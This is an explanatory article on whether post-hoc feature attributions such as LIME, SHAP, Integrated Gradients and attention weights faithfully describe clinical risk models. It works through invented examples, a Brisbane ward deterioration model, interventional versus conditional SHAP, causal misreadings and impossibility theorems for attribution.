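# Whether post-hoc explanations of clinical risk models reflect the models' reasoning, and how to validate them

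## What does it mean for an explanation to reflect a risk model's reasoning?

A clinical risk model uses available data to estimate the probability that a patient will suffer a future health event, such as death within a year, readmission within a month or sudden decline on the ward within hours. The output is usually a single number, which staff use to decide whom to look at first. A diagnostic model, by contrast, looks for a disease that is usually already present, such as a tumour in a scan. *Explainable AI for Clinical Risk Prediction* (Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu, 2023) draws this distinction but concedes that it blurs in medical imaging. The distinction matters here because nobody can check a risk estimate on the spot. A radiologist who doubts a diagnostic model can look at the scan again, but a doctor who sees a high risk of deterioration for a patient who looks well can judge the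 estimate only by the patient's condition and any reasons given with the number.

Older risk models, such as the Modified Early Warning Score, are inherently interpretable, meaning that a model's own structure serves as its explanation. The score uses five bedside signs: systolic blood pressure, pulse, breathing rate, temperature and level of consciousness. A nurse gives each sign points according to how far it is from normal, then adds them up. If a patient has six points, anyone can see which signs they came from. However, *MEWS++*, a paper on a machine-learning successor, notes that people usually define the rules for such scores by hand and that the alarm thresholds produce many false alarms.

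Newer models such as boosted trees and neural networks are harder to understand than points scores. Boosted trees are a sum of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier trees left. A single decision tree is a flow chart of yes-or-no tests and is easy to follow, but the sum is not, because oxygen saturation may appear in two hundred trees with a different cut-off in each, and its effect in any one tree depends on the other tests along the way. A neural network passes the inputs through layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions, and the intermediate values need not correspond to anything a clinician could name. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) uses the term "simulatability" for transparency at the level of the entire model. A points score has this property, but a sum of several hundred trees lacks it even for someone with the complete code.

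### A ward model that predicts deterioration

The Princess Alexandra Hospital in Brisbane used a rule-based system, Between the Flags, that raises a red flag when a vital sign leaves its permitted range. *Explainable machine learning for real-time deterioration alert prediction to guide pre-emptive treatment* (Brankovic, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2022) describes models built to predict that red flag two to eight hours in advance. The team trained them on the records of 48,298 patients. The inputs were age, sex, length of stay so far, the number of observations staff had recorded, and summaries of the vital signs over the previous 24 hours, such as minimum, maximum, average and recent slope.

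The more complex models performed better. The team scored the models by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a model finds rare true events without many false alarms. At eight hours, about 8% of records led to a red flag, so guessing would score about 0.08. Logistic regression (a weighted sum of the inputs, which a person can read) scored 0.38, boosted trees scored 0.52, and the team's preferred version, which averaged 1,000 separate decision trees, scored 0.53.

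In the team's design, a clinician sees a coloured circle with a risk index beside a ranked list of the factors that contributed most, with high values in red and low ones in blue. One patient's list began with low respiratory rate, oxygen saturation, supplemental oxygen and low systolic blood pressure. The list is a post-hoc explanation, an account of a prediction that a separate method produces after the model is trained. Specifically, it is a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its contribution to one prediction. The method was SHAP, which averages an input's effect over all the orders in which the inputs could be added.

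A year later, Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*, used data from the same hospital and applied explainable AI (XAI) methods to three eight-hour models: a logistic regression, a set of boosted trees and a neural network. Across all patients, the top five factors for the boosted trees were length of stay, oxygen saturation, systolic blood pressure, the number of vital signs recorded and the lowest oxygen saturation. Length of stay and the number of vital signs recorded describe what the hospital had been doing and give little direct information about the patient's body.

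### Three senses of "the model's reasoning"

A risk model has no reasons in the sense in which a doctor has them, so the phrase needs a more exact meaning. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on language-processing models whose vocabulary has since spread to medicine, asked what a model's reasoning process is and how anyone could compare two of them. They found no standard answer. At least three readings are available:

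- Input-output behaviour: the risk that the model returns for each possible patient record.
- Internal computation: the procedure that turns a record into a risk, with all its trees and cut-offs or its layers and weights.
- The causal chain behind one output: the steps that the procedure actually went through for this patient at this hour.

Two models can behave identically but compute their outputs differently. Suppose a model assigns high risk to patients whose oxygen saturation is below 90% and who have been in hospital for more than ten days, and low risk to everyone else. One programmer writes this as a decision tree that tests oxygen first, and another writes a tree that tests length of stay first. The two trees return the same risk for every possible patient. But for a patient on day three with a saturation of 97%, the first tree returns low risk after testing only oxygen, and the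 second does so after testing only length of stay. So which fact produced the low risk depends on which tree the doctor is using.

Trained networks can also behave identically while working differently inside. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 small networks that track, with 100% accuracy, whether a sequence of binary digits contains an odd or even number of ones. The researchers replaced the activity of chosen internal units with activity from a different input, and looked for the smallest group of units whose replacement made the network give that input's answer. This group had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. The task is far simpler than interpreting a patient record, but the point is general. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural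 networks, explains that it matters because, of two models that behave alike, one may depend on robust features and the other on a shortcut. Tests on patients similar to those in the training data will not distinguish the two models, but tests on less similar patients may.

The causal chain behind a single output is the easiest of the three to obtain. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) observes that a full trace of a network's computation on one input is always available, and that it amounts to a formal proof that the network gives that output. *Contextual Trust* (2023) calls this kind of access to a particular execution "run transparency". For the Brisbane model, the trace would be the patient's path down each of 1,000 trees, which would be perfectly accurate but useless to a doctor on a ward round.

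A ranked list with one number per input cannot record the order of a model's tests or the contents of a hidden layer. *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, 2025), a theoretical framework for biomedicine, describes a model as a causal chain of transformation steps and notes that the original version of SHAP uses only the model's predictions for inputs close to the patient's. Barez and colleagues group SHAP with LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the complex model's outputs near one patient. Both methods identify which inputs matter but leave out the computation that links them to the output.

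A feature attribution therefore describes input-output behaviour, usually for inputs close to one patient's. It supports a limited causal claim about how the model's output would change if an input were different, but it doesn't describe the steps in between. A method that uses only inputs and outputs must return the same list for both of the trees above. For the patient on day three, it will normally credit both oxygen and length of stay, though each tree used only one of them.

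Whether this is a defect depends on who is asking. A doctor who suspects a loose oxygen probe wants to know whether the risk would fall if the reading were normal, which is a question about the model's behaviour. A developer who wants to know how the model will fail in another hospital has more use for an account of its computation. A reader who takes an answer to the doctor's question as an answer to the developer's will be misled. Researchers have sometimes confused the two questions as well. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of explanations rest on an assumption, often unstated, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The two trees satisfy this assumption only if "reasoning" means just behaviour.

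Some attributions do not even match the model's behaviour. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, used survey data on 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicted five-year mortality from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. They left out body mass index, then explained the model with two versions of the same attribution method. One version gave body mass index no credit. The other gave it some, because it is correlated with the inputs the model used. The second explanation is "true to the data" and could help someone studying mortality, but it describes the model incorrectly.

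### Faithfulness, plausibility, usefulness and cause

Faithfulness, which many medical papers call fidelity, is how accurately an explanation describes what the model did. Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, divide it into soundness (the explanation is truthful about the model) and completeness (it gives enough information to compute the output from the input). A list of ten factors might be sound but cannot be complete.

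Plausibility is how well an explanation agrees with what a clinician expects or knows. If a panel of doctors approves of an explanation, that is evidence that it is plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg go further and argue that human judgement should not be part of a test of faithfulness, because a person who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation would not need one.

An explanation is useful if showing it improves a decision or an outcome. Markus and colleagues stress that usefulness varies with the user's expertise and the explanation's purpose. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg show with an invented example. A system explains its output by highlighting parts of a text. It highlights random meaningful words when the output is right and random punctuation when the output is wrong. Users learn to distrust outputs explained by highlighted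 punctuation and make better decisions, even though none of the highlights reflect how the system produced its output.

Whether a listed factor caused the patient's illness is another separate question, and the one most easily confused with the others on a ward. Hospital records mix facts about the body with facts about care. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), which includes a case study of a model for predicting kidney injury, gives the example of a laboratory test, whose value is a physiological signal but whose timing may be an operational one. The count of recorded vital signs in the Brisbane data is similar. Staff measure sicker patients more often, so a high count predicts a red flag, but taking fewer measurements would not treat the illness.

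An explanation that lists length of stay first may be entirely faithful, since the boosted trees may well have put more weight on that input than on any other. A doctor treating a breathless patient will probably find it implausible, or at least irrelevant. It also can't guide treatment, because no one can undo the days already spent in hospital. Brankovic and colleagues state that the patterns such methods expose are "not causal", though a pattern may sometimes happen to match a cause.

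Their own benchmark shows how easily the questions can be confused. For each red flag that a model had correctly predicted, they checked whether the top factor in the explanation matched the vital sign that later set off the flag. For the boosted trees, the match rate was 48%, but in 37% of the cases the top factor was an administrative one such as length of stay, which can never match a vital sign. Excluding those cases raised the match rate to between 75% and 80% across the methods, and for the boosted trees the smaller denominator is enough to account for the rise. A high match rate is useful to a doctor who wants to know what is about to go wrong, but it is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a perfectly faithful explanation of a model that relies on length of stay would fail the test every time.

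Readers also add things that the list does not contain. In a companion paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) recast faithfulness as accurate causal information about the model's decision process and described how people use such information to attribute beliefs and intentions to the model. Someone who notices that a translation system always renders "doctor" as male may conclude that the system believes all doctors are men. Similarly, for the patient with the low respiratory rate, Brankovic and colleagues wrote that a clinician would learn from the list that the danger was respiratory failure of the kind caused by too much opiate medication. That interpretation may be clinically sound, but it came from the doctors who read the list, because the model only estimated the chance of a red flag and had no category for respiratory failure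 or opiates.

In their review of 89 publications, Mesinovic and colleagues warn that without adequate outside testing, post-hoc explanations are "merely approximations of the model's decision protocol", and that relying on them alone to judge the model's decisions "could be just another source of error". A doctor may dismiss a correct warning because a faulty explanation makes it look absurd, or accept a bad estimate because the explanation looks sensible. Jacovi and Goldberg suspect that a plausible but unfaithful explanation is the worst case, because it gives the doctor no reason to check further.

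An explanation can be acceptable even if it only approximates the model. Any explanation shorter than the model loses information, so it will differ from the model's computation for some patients. Jacovi and Goldberg consider strict faithfulness a "unicorn" that researchers will probably never find. They would prefer a graded measure of how faithful a method is for a given model or group of patients. A doctor treating one patient needs the most specific form of that measure, which would show whether the explanation is wrong for that patient.

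## How do the common methods compute an explanation?

Most explanations of clinical risk models come from LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients or attention-based attribution. All four produce feature attributions, so their results look alike, but the numbers measure different things. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics behind such methods, argue that all of them rest on assumptions. Before a method can credit an input, someone has to decide what counts as that input being absent, which patients to compare with, and how far from the patient's own data to look. Software often makes these choices by default, and the ranked list of features that clinicians see doesn't show which choices were made.

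For example, two invented risk models both use two warning signs, such as low blood pressure and fast breathing, each present or absent. Model A returns a risk of 5% with neither sign, 10% with one and 45% with both, so its estimate is high only when both are present. Model B returns 5% with neither sign and 45% with one or both, so either sign is enough for a high estimate. A patient with both signs gets 45% from each model, but if a doctor corrects one sign, Model A's estimate falls to 10% while Model B's stays at 45%.

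### LIME

A complicated function may be nearly straight in the neighbourhood of one point. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, relies on this. It works in four steps:

1. Describe the patient as a list of components that can be switched on or off, such as "has a headache".
2. Switch components off at random to make many artificial variants of the patient, and run the model on each.
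3. Give each variant a weight that shrinks with its distance from the patient. The usual weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance and σ is a width that the user sets.
4. Fit a linear model to the weighted results, usually with a cap on the number of components it may use. Its coefficients are the explanation.

LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), where f is the risk model, z is a variant, π(z) is its weight, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a patient whom a model has labelled as having flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the label and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. Using 5,000 variants, they explained one prediction from a forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop.

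The patient with two warning signs has only four possible variants. Suppose LIME uses each variant once and halves its weight for every sign removed. The fitted line then gives each sign 25 points of risk in Model A and about 13 in Model B. Each figure is a weighted average of how much removing the sign lowers the risk when the other sign is present and when it is absent, with the first effect counted twice as heavily as the second. The two effects are 35 and 5 points in Model A, and 0 and 40 in Model B.

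A narrower width moves the coefficients towards 35 and 0, which are the true effects of correcting one sign. A wider one moves them towards 20 in both models, and the difference between the models disappears. The patient's data do not determine the right width. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) describes LIME's choice of weights as heuristic and shows that its explanations can fail to add up to the prediction. Here, the line for Model A puts the patient's risk at about 42% instead of 45%, and gives someone with neither sign a risk of minus 8%.

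A real record has far too many variants for LIME to try them all, so it samples them at random, which adds another source of variation. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, a 2019 paper on uncertainty in LIME, warns users not to overlook the uncertainty from LIME's sampling and fitting. Ribeiro and colleagues also concede that if the model is strongly nonlinear even close to the patient, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring how well the linear explanation fits the variants and showing the user the result.

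LIME can show which inputs change the model's output near a given patient's values, and how steeply, if a linear approximation is accurate enough there.

### SHAP

SHAP borrows from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 a way to divide a team's winnings among players who had contributed unequally. Lundberg and Lee treated the inputs as players and the prediction as the winnings. The calculation starts from the risk expected when none of the patient's values is known. It then adds the values one at a time and credits each input with the change that follows. The size of the change can depend on which inputs are already in place, so SHAP averages over every possible order:

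φᵢ = Σ w(S) × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)), where w(S) = |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M!

- φᵢ is the credit for input i, and M is the number of inputs.
- S is a set of inputs that does not include i. The sum runs over all such sets, and |S| is the number of inputs in the set.
- v(S) is the risk expected from the model when only the values in S are known.
- v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is the change in that risk when input i joins the set.
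- w(S) is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. An exclamation mark means a factorial, so 4! is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1.

Two signs can be added in two orders, and each order gets a weight of one half. SHAP measures contributions against a baseline, which here is a patient with neither sign.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Change when a sign joins first | 10 − 5 = 5 points | 45 − 5 = 40 points |
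| Change when it joins second | 45 − 10 = 35 points | 45 − 45 = 0 points |
| SHAP value of each sign | 20 points | 20 points |
| Risk after correcting one sign | 10% | 45% |

SHAP gives 20 points to each sign in both models, even though their decision rules differ. The values add up exactly to the 40 points that separate the patient from the baseline. But a doctor who sees "+20, +20" cannot tell whether correcting the blood pressure alone would remove most of the estimated risk or none of it.

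This happens because each SHAP value combines two kinds of effect. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues, 2024) splits a prediction into main effects, which each input has by itself, and interaction effects, which inputs have only in combination. A SHAP value is the input's main effect plus an equal share of every interaction it takes part in. In Model A, each sign has a main effect of 5 points and the pair has an interaction of 30, so each sign gets 5 + 15 = 20. In Model B, each sign has a main effect of 40 and the interaction is −40, because the second sign adds nothing to the first, so each sign gets 40 − 20 = 20.

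*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018), which developed a version of SHAP for trees, also proposes SHAP interaction values. These report main effects and pairwise interactions separately, so they would distinguish Model A from Model B. However, a model with 50 inputs has 1,225 pairs, which is too many for a bedside display. Changing the baseline also distinguishes the two models. If the baseline is a patient who has only the low blood pressure, fast breathing gets 35 points in Model A and none in Model B, which answers the doctor's question about correcting the breathing.

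The argument for using SHAP anyway rests on a theorem. Lundberg and Lee proved that, once v is fixed, the Shapley formula is the only way to share out credit that has three properties:

- Local accuracy: the credits and the baseline risk add up to the prediction.
- Missingness: an input that is absent gets no credit.
- Consistency: if a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, the credit for that input does not fall.

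Not every method is consistent, as an example from Lundberg and colleagues shows. A small tree returns a risk score of 80 for patients with both fever and cough, and 0 for everyone else. An older method for trees considers only the order in which the tree tests features along the patient's path. If the tree tests fever first, that method gives cough 40 points for a patient with both symptoms. A second tree adds 10 points to the score of everyone with a cough, and so tests cough first. Cough now matters more, but the older method cuts its credit from 40 points to 25, while SHAP raises it from 30 to 35.

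The researchers also showed the original tree to 34 people recruited online, who most often divided the credit equally, as SHAP does. This supports SHAP's plausibility but not its faithfulness. The theorem doesn't establish faithfulness either, because both "+20, +20" explanations satisfy all three properties.

LIME and SHAP are closely related. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's fitting procedure returns Shapley values if it uses a particular set of weights and no penalty for complexity. Those weights are infinite for the complete record and for the baseline, so the line for the two-sign patient must pass through exactly 45% and 5%. The 40-point difference is split equally between the two signs because they play the same role.

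SHAP suits the question of how to divide the difference between this patient's risk and a baseline risk among the inputs. LIME instead estimates a slope near the patient, so the two methods' results can differ even when both work as intended. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a primer for clinical researchers, lists SHAP and LIME together as answers to why a specific patient received a prediction, but the two-sign example shows that this grouping is too coarse.

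### The fast version for trees

The number of sets in the Shapley formula doubles with every added input, so a model with 50 inputs has about a million billion sets. Lundberg and colleagues developed Tree SHAP, a faster way to compute Shapley values for models made of decision trees.

To estimate v(S) for one tree, the algorithm starts at the top. If a node tests an input in S, the algorithm follows the patient's branch. If the node tests any other input, the algorithm goes down both branches and averages the results, weighting each branch by the number of training patients who went that way. Repeating this for every set would still take too long, so Tree SHAP goes through the tree once and tracks what proportion of the sets of each size would reach each leaf. It keeps the sizes separate because w(S) depends on the size of S.

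The computing time then grows with T × L × D² instead of T × L × 2ᴹ, where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in a tree, D the greatest depth and M the number of inputs. Explaining a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 inputs took 0.08 seconds. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues applied the method to three medical datasets in *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019). They stress that the result has no sampling noise, so running the method twice on the same patient gives the same list.

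"Exact" here means exact for this way of averaging over branches, which depends on the tree's layout. Liu and colleagues built two trees that test the same two inputs in a different order and return identical predictions for every record. For one record, both trees predicted 10, and the average was 7. The branch-averaging method gave one input +4.25 in one tree and −1.25 in the other. Averaging the model's output over the actual records instead gave that input +1.5 in both trees. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) reports the same defect.

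Such explanations normally depend only on a model's inputs and outputs, but the numbers from this version of SHAP also depend on the order of the tests. A reader cannot work out that order from the numbers.

Users may not know which version they are using. According to the SHAP software library's documentation, the default is to average over real patients if the user supplies a background dataset and over branches otherwise. According to the same page, the default values for classifiers built with XGBoost, a widely used library for boosted trees, are in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a risk p. In these units, each warning sign gets about 1.37 in both models. Adding 1.37 raises a risk of 5% to 17%, and adding it again raises the risk to 45%, so a value in log-odds has no fixed equivalent in percentage points.

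### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients is a method for neural networks. It uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes very slightly. (A decision tree's output is flat between cut-offs, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and the method has nothing to work with.)

The gradient at the patient's own record can mislead. Suppose a network's risk estimate rises with blood lactate up to some level and is flat beyond it. For a patient well past that level the gradient is zero, although lactate is the reason the estimate is high. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoid this by adding up gradients along a straight path from a baseline to the patient:

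IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ) dα

F is the network, x is the patient's record, and x′ is the baseline record. α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the patient, so x′ + α(x − x′) is a record part of the way between them. The fraction is the gradient for input i at that record. In practice, software averages the gradient at evenly spaced points on the path, then multiplies the average by the difference between the patient's and the baseline's values for input i.

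Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough. The attributions should add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the patient and the baseline, so developers can check the sum and add points if it is off.

Gradients can be applied to Models A and B only if a sign can be partly present, with the risk changing smoothly in between. In the simplest such version, the gradient at the patient's record is 35 points per sign in Model A and 0 in Model B, the same as the effects of correcting one sign. Averaged over the path from neither sign to both, the gradient is 20 points per sign in each model. The path never passes through a patient with only one sign, so Integrated Gradients produces the same ambiguous list as SHAP.

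The two methods don't always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of 0 and 0 and an input of 1 and 3. Along the straight path the first value is always the smaller, so Integrated Gradients gives it all the credit. The Shapley method gives each input half, because the output rises above 0 only when both inputs do. They call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other. They had argued that Integrated Gradients was the natural choice among methods that follow a path, but others later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) give four sets of conditions that each single it out.

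Integrated Gradients is suited to measuring how much each input contributed as the record changed smoothly from a baseline to this patient, so the choice of baseline determines which question the explanation answers. For images, a common baseline is a black picture, but patient records have no obvious equivalent. Setting every input to zero would include a systolic blood pressure of zero, which describes someone without a circulation. If developers have rescaled each input so that zero is the average, the same baseline describes an average patient, who may already have a substantial risk.

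### Attention-based attribution

Some neural networks read a patient's record as a sequence of events, such as diagnoses, test results and prescriptions. The best-known design of this kind is the transformer, in which an attention layer updates its description of each event with a weighted average of information from all the events. If a layer puts a weight of 0.6 on a lactate result, that does not necessarily mean lactate accounts for most of the risk, although the weights look like an explanation because they are positive and add up to one.

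But the weight only measures how much the layer drew on that event. It has no plus or minus sign, so it doesn't show whether a result raised or lowered the risk, and later layers may not use the information. The input may also affect the output by other routes. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a recurrent network, which reads events in order and carries a memory forward, can use an event through that memory whatever its attention weight.

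Newer methods combine attention weights with gradients. In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested one such method on hospital records, which they call Chefer after the method's first author. Chefer weights the attention maps by their gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to each attention weight, and then aggregates the maps. An event with a weight of 0.1 and a steep gradient can therefore score higher than an event with a weight of 0.6 and a gradient near zero, which gets almost no credit. This comes closer to showing which events affected the output through attention than attention weights alone do. The method works only for models with attention layers, and its scores rank events but don't divide a known number of risk points among them.

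It also takes little computing time. Fan and colleagues estimate that explaining 137,778 mortality predictions would take about 300 hours with the general-purpose version of SHAP and 64 hours with LIME. Chefer was about 15 times faster than Integrated Gradients, which was faster than LIME. A hospital that wants an explanation for every patient may choose a method as much for its speed as for its theoretical basis.

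### True to the model or true to the data

To compute v(S), SHAP needs a risk estimate from a record with some values missing. Most models can run only on a complete record, so SHAP has to fill in the missing values. The Shapley formula does not specify how, and researchers have disagreed about it.

Interventional SHAP fills in the missing inputs with values from other patients, regardless of the known inputs, which breaks any correlation between the two. Conditional SHAP, which some papers call observational, uses only values from patients who match on the known inputs, which preserves the correlation. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions of v agree only if the inputs are independent, which vital signs are not.

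Suppose a model uses only sign 1 and predicts a risk of 5% without it and 45% with it. Half of all patients have both sign 1 and sign 2, and the other half have neither. The average predicted risk is 25%, so for a patient with both signs, the explanation divides the 20 percentage points above average between the two signs.

- With interventional SHAP, learning that sign 1 is present raises the expected risk from 25% to 45%. Learning that sign 2 is present changes nothing, because the method still draws sign 1 from the whole population. Sign 1 gets 20 points and sign 2 gets 0.
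- With conditional SHAP, learning about either sign reveals the other. Whichever sign joins first raises the expected risk to 45%, and nothing is left for the one that follows. Each sign comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 10 points.

Conditional SHAP can assign importance to an input that the model does not use, as it did with body mass index in Chen and colleagues' mortality model. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls this the "indirect influence" debate and reports that some researchers want such inputs to receive importance, while others consider it a paradox.

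The case for being true to the model is that an explanation should describe the model it explains, so an input that can never change the output should get zero. Chen and colleagues tested the practical value of this approach with a logistic regression that predicted whether borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's inputs by SHAP value, then reset them to the average one at a time, starting with the highest. The predicted odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking.

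That result was close to guaranteed because the model is a weighted sum. In such a model, the interventional SHAP value of an input is its weight times the difference between the person's value and the average, which is also how much the output changes when the input is reset to the average. The experiment still shows what someone loses by acting on the other ranking, which leads them to spend effort on inputs the model barely uses.

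One argument for being true to the data is that interventional SHAP has to invent patient records. In the example, it runs the model on patients who have one sign without the other, and no such patient exists. The Brisbane ward models used both the current oxygen saturation and its minimum over the past 24 hours. Mixing values from different patients can produce a record with a current saturation of 85% and a 24-hour minimum of 94%. The model wasn't trained on such patients, so its output for them may be arbitrary, but that output is still averaged into the SHAP values. Brankovic and colleagues cite a warning that interventional values can be incorrect when inputs are highly correlated.

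Conditional values can also be better for discovering which inputs affect an outcome. Chen and colleagues took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then fitted a linear model designed to use few inputs, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, including genes that affect the response. Ranking genes by their conditional values spread credit across the group and recovered more of the 40. Spreading credit this way can also reveal when a model uses other inputs as a proxy for a characteristic its developers deliberately left out, such as ethnicity.

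Conditional SHAP also requires estimates of how every set of inputs depends on every other, which *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes as non-trivial to obtain. Errors in these estimates cause errors in the explanation even if the risk model works perfectly. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) proposes reporting separately how much credit comes from the model and how much comes from correlations among the inputs. In the example, the correlation moves 10 points from sign 1 to sign 2.

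Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the application, and that being true to the model is best for most uses where the aim is to explain the model itself. This seems right for a doctor deciding whether to believe a risk estimate. The invented patients remain a weakness, but Liu and colleagues observe that a model's behavior outside its training data can also be of interest. A developer worried about faulty readings would want to know about it.

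### What a SHAP value does not license

Neither version of SHAP supports the claim that an input causes the outcome. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues demonstrate this in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in the SHAP library's documentation. They simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription service, so they knew each input's true effect, and trained boosted trees to predict who would renew. SHAP showed that customers who reported more bugs were more likely to renew, although in the simulation reporting a bug had no effect and encountering one made renewal less likely. This pattern appeared because customers who needed the product used it more, reported more bugs and renewed anyway, and the model had no direct measure of need. Sales staff also offered discounts to customers who were likely to leave, so SHAP showed a negative relationship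 between discounts and renewal even though the true effect was slightly positive.

Padmanabhan and colleagues describe a well-known medical case of the same kind, in which a risk model learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of complications. Their risk was lower because they had received more aggressive care. A faithful explanation of the model would show asthma lowering the predicted risk, but using that explanation to guide treatment would be dangerous because these patients could lose the extra care that had protected them.

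For the same reason, the input at the top of a SHAP list is not necessarily the right treatment target. Padmanabhan and colleagues illustrate SHAP with an invented patient whose risk is 15% against an average of 10%: age adds 2 points, blood pressure adds 4, and current medications subtract 1. These values don't show that lowering the patient's blood pressure would help, or estimate the drugs' effect. To find a treatment target, researchers need a trial or a causal analysis that adjusts for factors affecting both the input and the outcome. That adjustment is possible only if those factors have been measured.

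Finally, a SHAP value does not measure how far the estimated risk would fall if the input returned to normal. In Model A each sign has 20 points, but correcting one lowers the risk by 35 points, while correcting one in Model B does not lower it at all. In the model that uses only sign 1, interventional SHAP gives that sign 20 points because it compares the patient's risk of 45% with an average of 25%, but correcting the sign lowers the estimate to 5%, a fall of 40 points.

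A doctor can change the input and run the model again to see how the estimate would respond. This predicts only the model's output, not the effect of treatment, which rarely changes just one input. For example, giving oxygen to a breathless patient on the Brisbane ward would raise both the saturation reading and the recorded oxygen flow, which is also an input. The estimated risk could then rise while the patient improved.

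## Why can an explanation differ from what the model does?

Two risk models can give a patient identical SHAP values and still respond differently when a doctor corrects one reading, as the models with two warning signs did. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this can happen in any sufficiently flexible class of models, for a family of attribution methods that includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Within such a class, these methods can't be relied on to predict how a model responds to a changed input any better than guessing.

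### One attribution, opposite behaviour

A method belongs to the family if it meets two conditions:

- Completeness, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy: the attributions add up to the model's output for the patient minus its average output over the baseline, so Σφⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)].
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

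Together, these conditions determine the attribution in every additive model of that kind: φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − E[fⱼ(Xⱼ)]. This is the function's value at the patient's reading minus its average over the baseline, so it doesn't measure how the model's output would change if the reading changed slightly.

Three invented models that use only the breathing rate show the consequence. The patient takes 24 breaths a minute, and the baseline patient takes 16.

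| Breaths per minute | Model C | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (baseline) | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| 22 | 16% | 24% | 16% |
| 24 (patient) | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 26 | 24% | 16% | 24% |
| Attribution | +10 points | +10 points | −10 points |

If the patient's breathing slows from 24 to 22 breaths per minute, Model C's estimate falls by 4 points and Model D's rises by 4, yet both explanations read "+10". Model E's estimate also falls by 4 points, but its explanation has the opposite sign.

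The general proof works the same way. It starts with any behaviour near the patient and any target attribution. It then extends the model outside that neighbourhood with straight lines, using slopes that make the average over the baseline produce the target. So for any two behaviours that a user wants to tell apart, there are two models, one with each behaviour, that have the same attribution. A rule that uses only the attribution must return the same answer for both.

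Bilodeau and colleagues express this in terms used for diagnostic tests. Suppose a user reads the attribution to decide whether the risk rises with the breathing rate. Sensitivity is how reliably the user detects this when it is true, and specificity is how reliably the user rules it out when it is false, each measured on the worst model in the class. They prove that specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity. A coin toss achieves 50% on both, and no way of reading the attribution can guarantee better.

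The theorem requires that the input can vary around the patient's value, that some of the baseline lies outside that neighbourhood, and that the model class is rich enough to contain the tilted models. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the last condition. Linear models do not, and attributions recover their behaviour correctly. The formal statement does not cover boosted trees, because their output changes in steps rather than slopes. However, the construction only needs freedom to adjust the output far from the patient, which a large sum of trees allows.

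The theorem shows that the problem can arise somewhere in a class of models, but not that it arises in a particular hospital's model. To see how often it arises in trained models, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight public datasets, five tabular and three of images. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output moved. Then they tested whether the attributions could predict the direction of the change, or whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every test. LIME and plain gradients, which are not complete and so are not covered by the theorem, did much better on some of the tabular datasets but no better than chance on the images. None of the datasets held patient records, so the size of the problem in clinical models is still unknown.

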